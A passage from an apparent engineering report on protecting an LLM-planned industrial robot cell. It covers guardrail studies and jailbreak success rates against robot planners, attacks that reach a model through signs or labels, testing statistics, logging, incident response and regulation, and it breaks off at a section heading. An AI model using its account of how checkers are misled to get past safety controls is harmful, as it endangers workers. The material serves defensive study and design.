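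RoboGuard is a checker that uses a language model to write rules and ordinary software to enforce them. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested it on a wheeled robot that planned its routes with GPT-4o (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025).

Its designers first give it general rules, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. While the robot works, a separate copy of GPT-4o uses a map of the surroundings to turn these rules into precise constraints. If the map shows a person in one area, for example, the constraint might forbid the robot to enter it. The constraints are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. In the other stage, software compares the robot's plan with the constraints and replaces any plan that breaks them.

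The checking model never receives the user's instructions, so jailbreaks aimed at the planner don't reach it.

| Attack on the planner | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated jailbreak (RoboPAIR) | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full knowledge of RoboGuard | Not applicable | 5.2% |

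Each figure comes from 210 trials in simulated environments. RoboGuard also stopped every attack in a smaller test on the physical robot, and the robot still completed all ten safe tasks.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the enforcing software always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints, but they can't prove that the constraints are the right ones. In the failures, the model had left out a constraint, for instance because it did not recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one test rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

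Each check takes one extra request to a model and about 4,300 tokens. At 400 choices a shift, the casting cell would use 1.7 million extra tokens a day, mostly to keep working out that the arm shouldn't load a full fixture, a rule engineers can write once. The enforcing stage would be useful in the cell even without the language model, because temporal logic can express rules about the order of actions.

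### A warning in the prompt and a rule about distance

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, combined three measures on a mobile robot that searched a room for a target. They warned GPT-4o that the human instruction might come from an attacker, and they included a record of earlier commands and their results in each new request. Before any forward movement, a fixed rule subtracted the planned travel distance from the laser sensor's reading in each direction ahead, and rejected the command if too little clearance remained. After a rejection, the model had up to three more attempts.

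The study doesn't report how often the robot moved unsafely, so its results can't be compared with RoboGuard's. Its main measure, a score that combines exploration with success in finding the target, was 0.50 without attacks. Openly harmful instructions reduced the score to 0.22, and the defences restored it to 0.50. Subtler instructions that diverted the robot from its goal reduced it to 0.13, and the defences raised it only to 0.23.

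The model missed most attacks despite the warning. With the defences on, it identified 30% of the openly harmful instructions and 32% of the subtle ones, so much of the improvement in scores probably came from the other two measures. Response times in the simulator rose by 1 to 1.6 seconds, and token use rose by 2% to 4%.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the benefit as a 30.8% improvement in one set of tests and 325% in another. Both figures average very different quantities, from token use to attack detection, so they are weak evidence about physical safety. The researchers' distance rule would also need changing for an arm, because it treats turning as inherently safe. That is roughly true of a small round robot, but a turning arm can swing a heavy casting into anything within reach.

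### Fixed rules or a second model?

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared six checkers in the same simulated household. GPT-4o planned the robot's actions, and the tests used five kinds of jailbreak meant to make the robot do harm, such as starting a fire. The table shows five of the checkers.

| Checker | How it decides | Attacks that ended in harm | Time added per safe task |
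|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 0.00 s |
| RoboGuard | Model writes rules, software enforces them | 23.9% | 7.59 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading only the instruction | One model trained to spot harm | 20.1% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | Several model agents debate | 13.4% | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | Model reasons about each action, rules enforce the result | 5.8% | 22.81 s |

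RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, which makes it useless for production. AgentSpec wrongly blocked only 3.4%.

RoboGuard did far worse here than in its designers' tests. The robots, tasks and hazards all differed, so both results may be accurate, but a factory shouldn't expect the designers' 2.3% in its own cell. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), which proposes a rival checker, reran RoboGuard's 70 harmful prompts with a newer Gemini model. Seven got past RoboGuard, compared with two for a single model acting as judge. The difference is only five prompts, but it suggests RoboGuard's more elaborate design doesn't always catch more harmful prompts.

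Fixed rules look like the weakest choice on these figures, largely because the household has far more possible states than the casting cell, where engineers can list the unsafe ones. Rules also give the same answer every time, and engineers can test them exhaustively before production.

A second model is more useful for cases the fixed rules don't cover. It could compare photographs of the cell with its usual appearance and call an operator if someone had left a ladder beside the fixture. The model should be able to stop a command but not overrule a rejection, because otherwise anyone who misled it could bypass the fixed rules.

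Whether one attack can mislead both models depends mostly on their inputs. Xie and Wei-Kocsis gave their checking model the user's original instruction, so hostile text in that instruction would reach both models. RoboGuard withholds the instruction from its checking model but gives it a map that depends on the robot's sensors. If the mapping software copied the words on signs into the map, an attacker could use a sign to get hostile text to the checking model.

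Similar models may also share weaknesses. Huang and colleagues criticise checking by several models because it often relies on the alignment of a single model family. Suppose an attack misleads the planner once in 100 attempts and the checker once in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 1,000 attempts. If every attack that misleads the planner also misleads the checker, both fail once in 100 attempts, as often as the planner alone.

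Using models from different developers should help, though it may not make them fully independent. Giving the checker less to read is more dependable. Wang and colleagues found that adding the robot's camera image made two trained checkers worse. At the planning stage, Llama Guard missed 44% of attacks with text alone and 66% when it also had the image. A checking model in the casting cell could receive the proposed skill, the sensor readings and the order's fixed fields, but not the note or the photograph. This would keep it safe from the planner's attackers, but fixed rules can already handle those inputs, so a second model would add little.

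### Keeping people safe without the network

The safety controller should protect people from the arm, because it monitors the entire movement and can stop it. Even a perfect command checker is no substitute. It runs on an ordinary computer that can crash, and it examines each command only once, before the movement begins, so it can't respond if somebody opens the gate three seconds later.

The emergency stop is a button wired to the safety controller, so it still works when the internet is down, the edge server has frozen or ransomware has locked the operator's screen. Speed limits belong in the safety controller because it measures the arm's actual speed, while the command checker can't detect a rewritten skill that moves too fast. Person detection belongs there because it must always respond within a fixed time. The fenced cell uses a gate switch for this. A cell without a fence would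 need something like a laser scanner, also wired to the safety controller.

Engineers can test how quickly and reliably such a device responds, and the results remain valid until somebody changes it, but they can't do the same for a cloud model that a provider may alter. Keeping the safety controller off the factory network, as the casting cell does, also protects it from the kind of remote tampering that Triton attempted. The model may send requests to stop or slow the arm, but it must have no way to release a stop, raise a limit or switch off a sensor.

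Robots outside factories can use a similar division. *VoiceGuard* (2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that takes spoken requests. The prototype needs a network connection to interpret them, but it handles the word "stop" on the device. In tests with laboratory staff, it halted on every stop command.

A short calculation shows what happens if person detection has to wait for the cloud. Safety engineers work out how far from the danger a sensor must detect somebody with the formula

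S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance, K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from detection until the arm stops. C is an allowance for how far someone could reach past the sensor before it reacts.

If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a system that stops the arm in 0.4 seconds needs 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres, plus C. Waiting 2 seconds for a cloud model to recognise the person would add the 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 metres they would walk before the arm began to brake, for a total of 3.84 metres plus C.

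Two seconds is also optimistic. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, the average reply took 4.7 seconds without an attack and up to 7.1 seconds with one, which would add between 7.5 and 11.4 metres. T has to cover the slowest response, so even these averages are too low. If the edge server waited for its full 10-second deadline, the extra distance would be 16 metres, and during an outage no distance would be enough.

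### What passes every test

The safety controller protects people and does nothing for the parts. Some commands can pass all seven tests and still ruin an order.

Permitted commands can do damage in the wrong sequence. Suppose the model loads a rough casting and then, before the mill has started, calls the skill that unloads it onto the pallet for finished parts. Each command passes because the fixture is empty for the loading and full for the unloading, and the door is open both times. Repeating the two commands 40 times would fill the customer's order with unmachined castings in 96 minutes. A checker catches this if it records whether each fixture is empty, loaded or milled, and allows the unloading skill only after the mill has reported a finished cycle. The MES can catch any unmachined castings the checker misses by comparing the number of milling cycles with the number of finished parts.

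Slightly wrong parameters can spoil parts without causing a collision. On a mixed pallet, position 11 might hold the right housing and position 12 a version that is 4 millimetres longer. If the model specifies position 12, the arm loads the longer casting into an empty fixture, and the mill cuts it with the wrong program. A length sensor in the fixture would catch the mistake before the cut; without one, somebody has to measure finished parts. If an operator measures the first part of each order and every tenth part after that, an error that starts just after a measurement could spoil ten parts in 24 minutes before anyone notices.

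The hardest case is when the checker has false information about the cell, because sound rules can then approve an unsafe command. In tests by Hong and colleagues, a robot arm successfully moved fruit into a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the other, the camera system gave the wrong position for an object near the edge of its view, and the arm collided with something as it reached for the fruit, even though the planned path had passed the simulation. Ravichandran and colleagues likewise warn that a badly corrupted map would make RoboGuard fail.

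An independent measurement is the main defence. When the gripper closes, the gap between its jaws shows whether it is holding a casting. A pressure switch in the fixture shows whether the casting has arrived, and a second door switch, wired directly to the robot controller, can expose a forged message that the door is open. The cell should stop whenever two of these readings disagree. The sensors need separate wiring, since one intruder or one broken cable could otherwise falsify both readings. If a casting sits crookedly and no sensor detects it, the robot controller can still stop the arm when the joints meet more resistance than usual. This may limit the damage to a dented casting and prevent a broken fixture.

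## Testing, monitoring and responding to an attack

A defence that looks sound in its design can fail because a checker rule is missing or because somebody switched off a certificate check during installation. Engineers find such mistakes by testing the cell in stages, starting where a failure does no harm. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise beginning with quick, rough tests on equipment built for testing, then using more realistic hardware, and moving to production only when those tests have gone well.

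### Four stages before unsupervised work

| Stage | What is real | What must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The model, the edge server's software and the command checker, with a virtual arm | In a replay of 8,800 recorded requests, the checker allows no unsafe command and wrongly blocks fewer than one good command in 200. Attack tests stay below a limit set in advance. |
| Motors disabled | Every computer, network and sensor in the cell | The cell rejects all forged, replayed and late commands. It switches to its fallback when somebody unplugs the internet line. |
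| Reduced speed, nobody inside | The moving arm, with plastic dummies for castings | All 12 skills finish without a collision. Opening the gate or pressing the emergency stop halts the arm every time. |
| Supervised production | Everything, with an operator watching | The model makes 2,000 choices, or five shifts' worth, with no unsafe command and no unexplained stop. |

The simulation needs its own account with the model provider because the cell's relay allows only 100 requests an hour. The agencies also warn against exposing production data in test systems, so engineers should remove customers' names from the recorded requests first.

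With the motors disabled, no skill can finish, so a small test program has to report to the edge server that each skill is complete. The same program can also send reports that conflict with the sensors. If it reports that a casting is loaded while the fixture's pressure switch detects nothing, the cell should stop.

The reduced-speed stage is the first chance to photograph real printed labels under the cell's lighting. It can't show whether the gripper will hold a heavy casting at full speed, so the engineers should raise the speed in steps during supervised production, with everyone still outside the fence.

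Later changes send the cell back to an earlier stage:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or standing instructions | Simulation, then one supervised shift |
| New or edited skill | All four stages for that skill and for sequences that include it |
| New tool, such as web search | The threat model, then simulation with hostile text in the tool's results |
| New data source, such as suppliers' data sheets | Simulation with hostile text in that source |
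| Moved camera, fixture or fence | Everything from the motors-disabled stage onwards |

A provider can also change a model without announcing it. Before each shift, the edge server could send the model the same 50 recorded requests and compare its choices with earlier ones. If 49 choices usually match and only 42 match one morning, the robot should run its fixed program until somebody knows why.

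### How to read an attack success rate

Suppose testers try 100 attacks on the cell and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 3%. If each attempt has a 3% chance of working, the chance that all 100 fail is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

or about one in 20. A rate much above 3% would produce a clean test less often than that, so testers can rule it out with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out 3% itself. As a shortcut, the highest rate that fits a clean test is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

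An attacker who gets 50 independent attempts at a 3% rate succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate that still fits | Chance of a success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

At two seconds per reply, 3,000 simulated attempts take 100 minutes, so a factory has little reason to stop at 100 attempts. The same shortcut applies to ordinary mistakes. Five supervised shifts without an unsafe command are still consistent with a rate of 0.15%, which would mean three unsafe commands in the next five shifts.

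These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Testers often write ten attacks and run each ten times. If each wording nearly always works or nearly always fails, the hundred runs are effectively only ten attempts, and if none succeeds, up to 26% of such wordings could still work. Wordings varied this much in Dorzhiev's filter test, where one disguise worked every time and most never did.

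Dependence between attempts also affects the attacker's chances. If 3% of labels always fool the model and the rest never do, an attacker who shows it the same label 50 times has a 3% chance of success, while one who tries 50 different labels has a 78% chance. An attacker who can see what the arm does will also learn from each failure, so later attempts will be better.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks makes a robot cell look safer than it is. Engineers fix the weaknesses the attacks expose, so after a few rounds the cell passes mainly because they have fitted it to those attacks. If the attacks have been published, model developers may also have trained on them. The engineers can hold back half of the set until the final test and write new attacks for every retest. They should also let a skilled tester who can see the standing instructions and the results attack the cell freely. A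 finding that this tester failed for 40 hours is harder to compare between products than a percentage, but it is probably a better guide to how the cell would withstand a determined attacker.

Any reported rate also depends on what the testers count as a success. If an attack misleads the model in 40 of 1,000 attempts and the checker stops 38 of the resulting commands, the success rate is 4% against the model and 0.2% against the cell. A factory needs both figures, because a new model version could raise the first and a relaxed checker rule could raise the second.

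### A record of each decision

After an incident, investigators need to find out whether a person, the model or an intruder caused it. Official guidance offers little detail on what data to keep for this purpose. *Everyone Needs AIR* (Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras, 2025) points out that standards for operational technology (OT) stress preserving evidence without specifying which data to capture, while guidance for office systems specifies the data but does not account for the constraints of OT.

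For the casting cell, each numbered request should leave one record with seven parts:

| Part of the record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Operator's instruction or work order, and who entered it | Whether the order itself was false |
| Full prompt, including the photograph and standing instructions | Whether hostile text reached the model |
| Model version and settings | Whether the model had changed |
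| The model's complete reply | Whether the model chose the wrong skill |
| Checker's decision, with the rule and sensor readings behind it | Whether the checker had false information |
| Command sent, with its number and signature | Whether somebody altered or added a command |
| Movement measured by the joints, gripper and fixture switch | Whether the arm did what the command asked |

Without the photographs, nobody could prove that a label had misled the model. At half a megabyte each, 400 photographs a shift take up 4.4 gigabytes in a month of 22 shifts, which is cheap to store.

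CISA and ASD's ACSC also want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. In the cell, commands from the model, the fixed program and a visiting technician should each carry a different name. Otherwise, a legitimate command from the fixed program looks like a forged one, because neither has a matching reply from the model.

The clocks on all devices have to agree. The model makes a choice every 72 seconds, so if the robot controller's clock is 72 seconds slow, investigators will match each movement to the wrong request. *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)* (Salfati and Pease, 2022) recommends setting every device's clock from one authoritative source and allowing for network delay. Accuracy to within one second would be enough to match commands in this system.

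Salfati and Pease also warn that logs are easy to modify. They advise storing them in a read-only repository and keeping their hashes somewhere else. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. The cell can send each record immediately to a log server that accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions. An intruder on the edge server could still add false records, but couldn't change those already on the log server. If the intruder deletes entries from the edge server, investigators can compare the two copies to see what the intruder wanted to hide.

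### Telling an attack from a fault

Salfati and Pease describe two mistakes in handling strange events in a factory: treating every fault as a possible attack, which exhausts the response team, and treating every fault as routine, which misses the start of a real attack. The first mistake is easy to make because false alarms can far outnumber real attacks. If an alarm sounds wrongly in one shift out of 50 and a real attack comes once in 5,000 shifts, staff will hear roughly 100 false alarms for each true one, even if the alarm never misses an attack.

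A scripted exercise at NIST illustrates the second mistake. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, describes a simulated attack on a laboratory cell with a robot and a conveyor. In the script, an intruder uses a stolen password to reach the engineering workstation while the factory is unstaffed and changes which product the conveyor is set to make. The conveyor then rejects the parts the operator had loaded for a different product and leaves them in a heap on the floor.

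After the second morning, managers reprimand the operator because camera footage shows the operator touching the control screen shortly before the end of the shift. The security analysts later find nothing suspicious in their alerts, because the intruder had used the factory's own software to enter a permitted value and so broke no rule. Staff catch the attack only after an engineer adds an alarm for unexpected connections to the PLC and two people stay through the unstaffed shift.

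The exercise was scripted and involved no language model, so it can't show how often operators get the blame. But the scenario is believable, and a model would make the mistake easier to make, because staff would be used to seeing it make a few odd choices each week.

Five signs deserve a closer look in the casting cell:

| Sign | Innocent cause | Possible attack | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
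| Robot commands without a matching model request | A technician or the fixed program is running the arm | Command spoofing, or an intruder on the edge server | Compare the robot controller's log with the relay's |
| A new network destination | The provider has added servers | Malware sending out data or looking for instructions | Keep blocking the address and ask the provider |
| Rising rejections by the checker | A new part or a failing door switch | Hostile text in an order, or somebody probing the rules | See which test fails, and for which customer |
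| Repeated replanning of the same step | A slipping gripper or dirty lens | False sensor readings or a misleading label | Look at the photographs and at the cell itself |
| Small shifts in product quality | Tool wear or a new batch of castings | Altered calibration or a rewritten skill | Compare programs and settings with trusted copies |

The last sign is the hardest to spot in single parts. Measuring every tenth part gives 20 measurements a shift. If individual parts normally vary by about 0.1 millimetres, the average of 20 normally varies by only about 0.02. A change of 0.1 millimetres would therefore be invisible in one part but obvious in the average. Tool wear tends to move that average gradually, whereas an overnight jump suggests that somebody has changed a setting.

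To avoid both mistakes, Salfati and Pease recommend that maintenance staff and security analysts talk briefly and agree that an event is a technical fault before anyone closes it. Until then, nobody should restart a computer without thinking, because a restart erases its memory and perhaps the only trace of an intruder.

### Where an office-style shutdown would be dangerous

An office security team can disconnect or switch off an infected laptop immediately, and the worst result is usually lost work. SANS cautions that in operational technology (OT), isolating systems indiscriminately or shutting them down automatically can damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. Powell and colleagues note that an intrusion prevention system, which automatically blocks suspicious traffic, could accidentally stop a safety function.

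If the clamps in the casting cell need power to hold, cutting power to the PLC during milling could release them while the tool is still turning. A magnetic gripper might also drop its casting. Remotely locking the touchscreen would stop the operator from seeing what the mill is doing. The safety controller should stay on during an attack, because it may be the only part of the cell that still protects people.

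This doesn't conflict with official advice in favour of isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) sets out steps for isolating vital OT from all other networks. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, a New Zealand government page on the same advice, explains that isolation can contain an attack in progress and allow staff to rebuild safely. Both concern isolation that operators prepare beforehand. Salfati and Pease also insist that staff should plan and test any such change before an incident. In the NIST exercise, the operator used a prepared control to separate the conveyor, robot and supervisory systems from the other networks, and production continued from local panels.

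The cell's engineers can decide in advance which connections to cut during an attack and what state to put the machines in. They can then practise these steps during the weekly hour without the model service.

### One incident, hour by hour

On Tuesday evening a technician updates the edge server and the engineering workstation from a USB stick, not knowing it carries malware. The key switch beside the arm is on for maintenance. The attack is discovered on Thursday.

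- **10:04, alarm.** In the past 15 minutes the relay has recorded 12 exchanges with the model service, but the robot controller has run 15 skills under the model's name. The firewall has also blocked the edge server from contacting an unfamiliar address.
- **10:05, make the cell safe.** Nobody is in danger, so the operator lets the arm put down its casting and the mill finish its cut. If the arm were moving towards a person or a closed door, the operator would press the emergency stop at once. The operator then switches off the robot's motors at the cabinet and padlocks the switch.
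- **10:15, cut the model link.** An engineer turns on a prepared set of firewall rules that disconnects the edge server from the cell, the MES and the model relay. The server itself stays on, to keep its memory intact.
- **10:30, preserve records.** The engineer photographs the screens, then copies the edge server's memory before its disk. The robot controller's log comes next, because a restart could erase it. Investigators will work only from copies, with a hash of each original and a list of everyone who has handled it.
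- **10:45, revoke keys.** While the copying continues, a colleague uses a clean computer to cancel the model service key, the edge server's certificate and its signing key, and asks the provider to save its record of recent use. The colleague also changes the passwords for the MES and remote access. The team talks by phone, since an intruder might be reading company email.
- **12:00, compare programs.** With a laptop kept for emergencies, the engineers compare the 12 skills, the PLC's logic and all settings with copies made before Tuesday. They find one difference: the "load casting" skill releases each casting 3 millimetres too high. A technician checks the safety controller separately at its cabinet and finds no change.
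- **13:30, work out the damage.** The movement records show the altered release from the first casting on Wednesday. About 250 castings need measuring. Managers also check the legal deadlines for reporting the incident.
- **14:00, rebuild.** The engineers reset the robot controller and the PLC and reload the trusted programs. They install a spare edge server with new keys and give the verifier the matching public key.
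- **17:00, test.** They test the loading and unloading skills with the motors disabled, then at reduced speed. Even at the normal pace, the two skills would take 96 minutes, so the work runs into the evening.
- **Friday 08:00, restart.** The cell starts milling identical housings on its fixed program. The model link stays closed.

An operator can load the mill by hand during an ordinary outage, but doing so before Thursday afternoon would have been a mistake, because an altered PLC program might have closed the clamps on somebody's fingers. The fixed program could not have taken over at 10:15 either, because it and the command checker both run through the edge server, which the intruder controlled.

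The comparison at noon has to cover settings as well as programs. In the NIST exercise, the intruder did not change the PLC's program, so comparing program files alone would have found nothing. An error message in the engineering software first led staff to the stolen account. Recordings of the account's remote sessions confirmed its role, because they showed changes that matched the plant's record of the product setting.

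A trusted copy may also be unsafe. According to Industrial Cyber's *NCCoE project on manufacturing focuses on Respond and Recover elements*, the last known good state may contain the same vulnerability, somebody may have tampered with the backup in storage, or it may hold dormant malware. The engineers can reduce the risk by keeping several dated copies offline and checking their hashes against a list stored elsewhere. They should also block the route the attack used before reconnecting anything, in this case by banning unchecked USB sticks.

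A restart within a day is optimistic because it depends on having a spare edge server, clean copies and a laptop with the right software ready before the attack. Powell and colleagues' team had given its engineering laptop to investigators, so it had to arrange with the vendor to move the software licence to a new machine before it could reload the PLC. The team then planned about four hours of downtime to replace and check the code. A factory that had to order a server or search for old programs could easily lose a week.

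Salfati and Pease leave the decision to end an incident to managers, who may have to decide before every question is answered. Because some component may still be infected, Salfati and Pease recommend closer supervision afterwards, with a named person responsible for each remaining task. The casting cell could run on the fixed program for two weeks under this supervision. The model should return only after the engineers have explained the three extra commands and the cell has passed all four test stages again.

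## Meeting the laws and standards

No single European law covers a robot that takes instructions from a cloud model. Machinery law deals with injuries, cybersecurity law with flaws and break-ins, and AI law mostly with systems whose failure could hurt people. After an attack, managers therefore have to work out which laws apply to them before they can check their reporting deadlines.

Suppose the casting cell is in Germany, and an integrator built it and sold it to the factory as a complete installation.

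| Party | What it supplies or does | Main duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm and its controller | Design them securely, explain how to install them safely, fix flaws and report exploited ones |
| System integrator | The finished cell | Assess the risks of the whole cell, including its connections, and declare that it meets the law |
| Software supplier | The edge server's program | Meet the same security duties as the robot maker, for its own product |
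| Model provider | The model service | Document the model for businesses that build on it; for the most powerful models, also secure them and report serious incidents |
| Factory operator | Runs the cell | Keep equipment safe for workers and, if the NIS2 directive applies, manage cyber risks and report serious incidents |

A factory that builds its own robot cell takes over the integrator's duties under machinery law. But the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, applies to companies that put products on the market, so a factory that writes its own edge software and never sells it has no manufacturer's duties under that act.

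### Security levels in IEC 62443

Laws tend to set goals and leave the methods to standards. Under IEC 62443, the series of standards that the zones and conduits in the cell's network are based on, engineers assess risk one zone at a time. They list what is in the zone, work out what an attack on it could do, and choose a target security level from 1 to 4. They then compare that target with the protection the zone has.

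| Level | Attacker the zone should withstand | Example in the casting cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody intends harm | A technician connects to the wrong controller |
| 2 | Somebody with simple means and general skills | A former employee tries an old password |
| 3 | Somebody with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems | A criminal group rewrites a skill |
| 4 | The same, with large resources and strong motivation | A state-backed group prepares for months |

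Level 2 might be enough for the site zone. The edge and engineering zones should meet level 3, because an intruder there could command the arm or change its programs. Equipment rated for level 3 doesn't achieve that level by itself, since a PLC that supports strong logins is still weak if the installer leaves the default password.

Two of the standard's detailed requirements apply well to a language model. The system must validate the form and content of any input that directly affects the process, which the command checker does. It must also put outputs into a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation, which the cell's fallback does. But the standard's security levels rank attackers by skill and resources, and an attack using a printed pallet label needs little of either, so it could still succeed against a zone that met every requirement for level 4.

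In this series, part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops and patches its products, part 4-2 the security features of each component, part 2-4 integrators and maintenance firms, and part 2-1 the factory's own security programme. The robot maker and the software supplier can show certificates for parts 4-1 and 4-2. The model provider does not fit neatly into any of these roles, because its product is never installed in the plant and can change without the factory's approval.

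### Cybersecurity in the robot safety standard

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot makers and part 2 is for the integrators who build robot cells. The 2025 edition, which replaced the 2011 edition, added cybersecurity requirements, but only where an attack could affect safety. Makers and integrators have to consider whether somebody with unauthorised access could create a hazard, and protect the robot if so.

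In the casting cell, this covers an intruder who raises the arm's speed limit or makes the screen show that the motors are off when they are on. It doesn't cover stolen orders, an idle mill or 250 castings released 3 millimetres too high. A factory that wants protection against those has to ask for compliance with IEC 62443 as well.

Both standards are voluntary, though a buyer can require them in a contract. Once the EU has cited an edition of a standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows that edition is legally presumed to meet the EU requirements the standard covers.

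### The European timetable

| Rule | Date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2: cybersecurity duties for companies in listed sectors | National laws due by 17 October 2024; Germany's took effect on 6 December 2025 | None, but several countries were late |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 | None |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Industry asked for a delay to the cybersecurity parts; the July 2026 amendments left the date alone |
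| Cyber Resilience Act: main duties | 11 December 2027 | None |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

#### Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the new regulation applies to robot cells that reach the market on or after 20 January 2027, and the directive applies to those that reach it earlier.

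IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes the new rules' section on protection against corruption, under which connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to "a hazardous situation". Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data from deliberate tampering, and the machine must keep evidence of changes to that software. The machine's control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

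The model service is a remote device that communicates with the cell, so the integrator has to show that no reply from it, genuine or forged, can endanger anyone. The separate safety controller makes this fairly easy, but it would be very hard if the integrator relied on the model to detect people.

The cell's existing record of each decision would provide some of the required evidence. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulations require one.

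#### AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a machine maker should not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The casting cell's planner is probably not high-risk. AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the machine itself. The amended act excludes AI used solely for purposes such as automation or convenience, without any safety role, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

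A lawyer could argue that the planner is a safety component, because the new definition also mentions danger to property and a wrong choice by the planner can break a fixture. Even then, the planner wouldn't be high-risk, because machinery law requires outside assessment of machine-learning systems only when they perform safety functions.

The factory must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, regardless of how the planner is classified. Since July 2026, it has not had to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

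#### NIS2

NIS2 applies to manufacturers in certain industries that have at least 50 staff, or whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. The industries include machinery, vehicles, electronics, electrical equipment and medical devices. A company that makes pumps belongs to the machinery industry, but a shop that only machines castings for other companies usually counts as metalworking, which is not on the list. The two can therefore have different duties under NIS2 even if their robot cells are identical.

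A covered factory must manage its cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and its managers must approve and oversee the measures. It must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. In the USB-stick attack, the engineers found the altered skill at noon on Thursday. If the managers then judged the incident significant, the early warning was due by noon on Friday, four hours after the cell restarted.

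A machining shop outside NIS2 may still have similar duties, because a pump maker that has to manage supplier risks can write those duties into its contracts with the shop.

#### Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, so it applies to the robot controller and to commercial edge software. How far it applies to cloud software depends on who wrote that software. The European Commission's draft guidance from March 2026 gives the example of an industrial robot that picks up parts. The robot sends camera images to a cloud service, which calculates where each part is and sends back commands. The robot's manufacturer designed the service, so it counts as part of the robot and has to meet the same requirements, even though it runs on another company's servers.

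The casting cell's model service is different because the provider sells it to anyone for any purpose. Under the draft, a manufacturer should treat such a service much like a bought-in component. The manufacturer must assess the risks, check the provider and build protection into its own product. Final guidance followed in July, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* confirms that it kept the robot example. The guidance is not binding and was to be formally adopted once all the language versions were ready.

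The final guidance is also relevant to the argument between Olesen and Mens about firewalls. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains that a manufacturer may rely on a protected network if that network is real and documented. But telling customers to use the product only on trusted networks does not replace authentication on a control interface. From December 2027, selling a new controller that acts on any correctly formed message will be hard to justify.

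Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless customers will use the product for less time. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that the period has to reflect how long people expect to use the product. For an arm that will probably work for 15 years, five years of updates would not be enough.

### The United States and Japan

The United States has no equivalent of these product laws for factory robots. NIST's guide to OT security is voluntary for private manufacturers, and its work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents that can act on outside systems.

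The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The federal safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots, so inspectors use this general duty along with rules on machine guards and on cutting power during maintenance. They can cite a voluntary standard to show that an industry recognises a hazard. The US version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, includes the new cybersecurity requirements, which would make it harder for an employer to argue after an injury that nobody could have expected an attack.

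Japan, where FANUC is based, also has stricter rules for physical safety than for cybersecurity. Employers must fence off an industrial robot or take equivalent measures where contact could endanger workers, and must give special training to people who program or inspect it. Since 2013 the labour ministry has accepted work beside an unfenced robot if a risk assessment shows it is safe. The economy ministry's 2022 guidelines on factory security are voluntary. A 2025 law on AI calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines. If the casting cell were in Japan, its owner could connect the cloud model without cybersecurity approval, but would still have to keep the fence or justify removing it on safety grounds.

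### Three changes to the cell

#### Adding a cloud model to an installed arm

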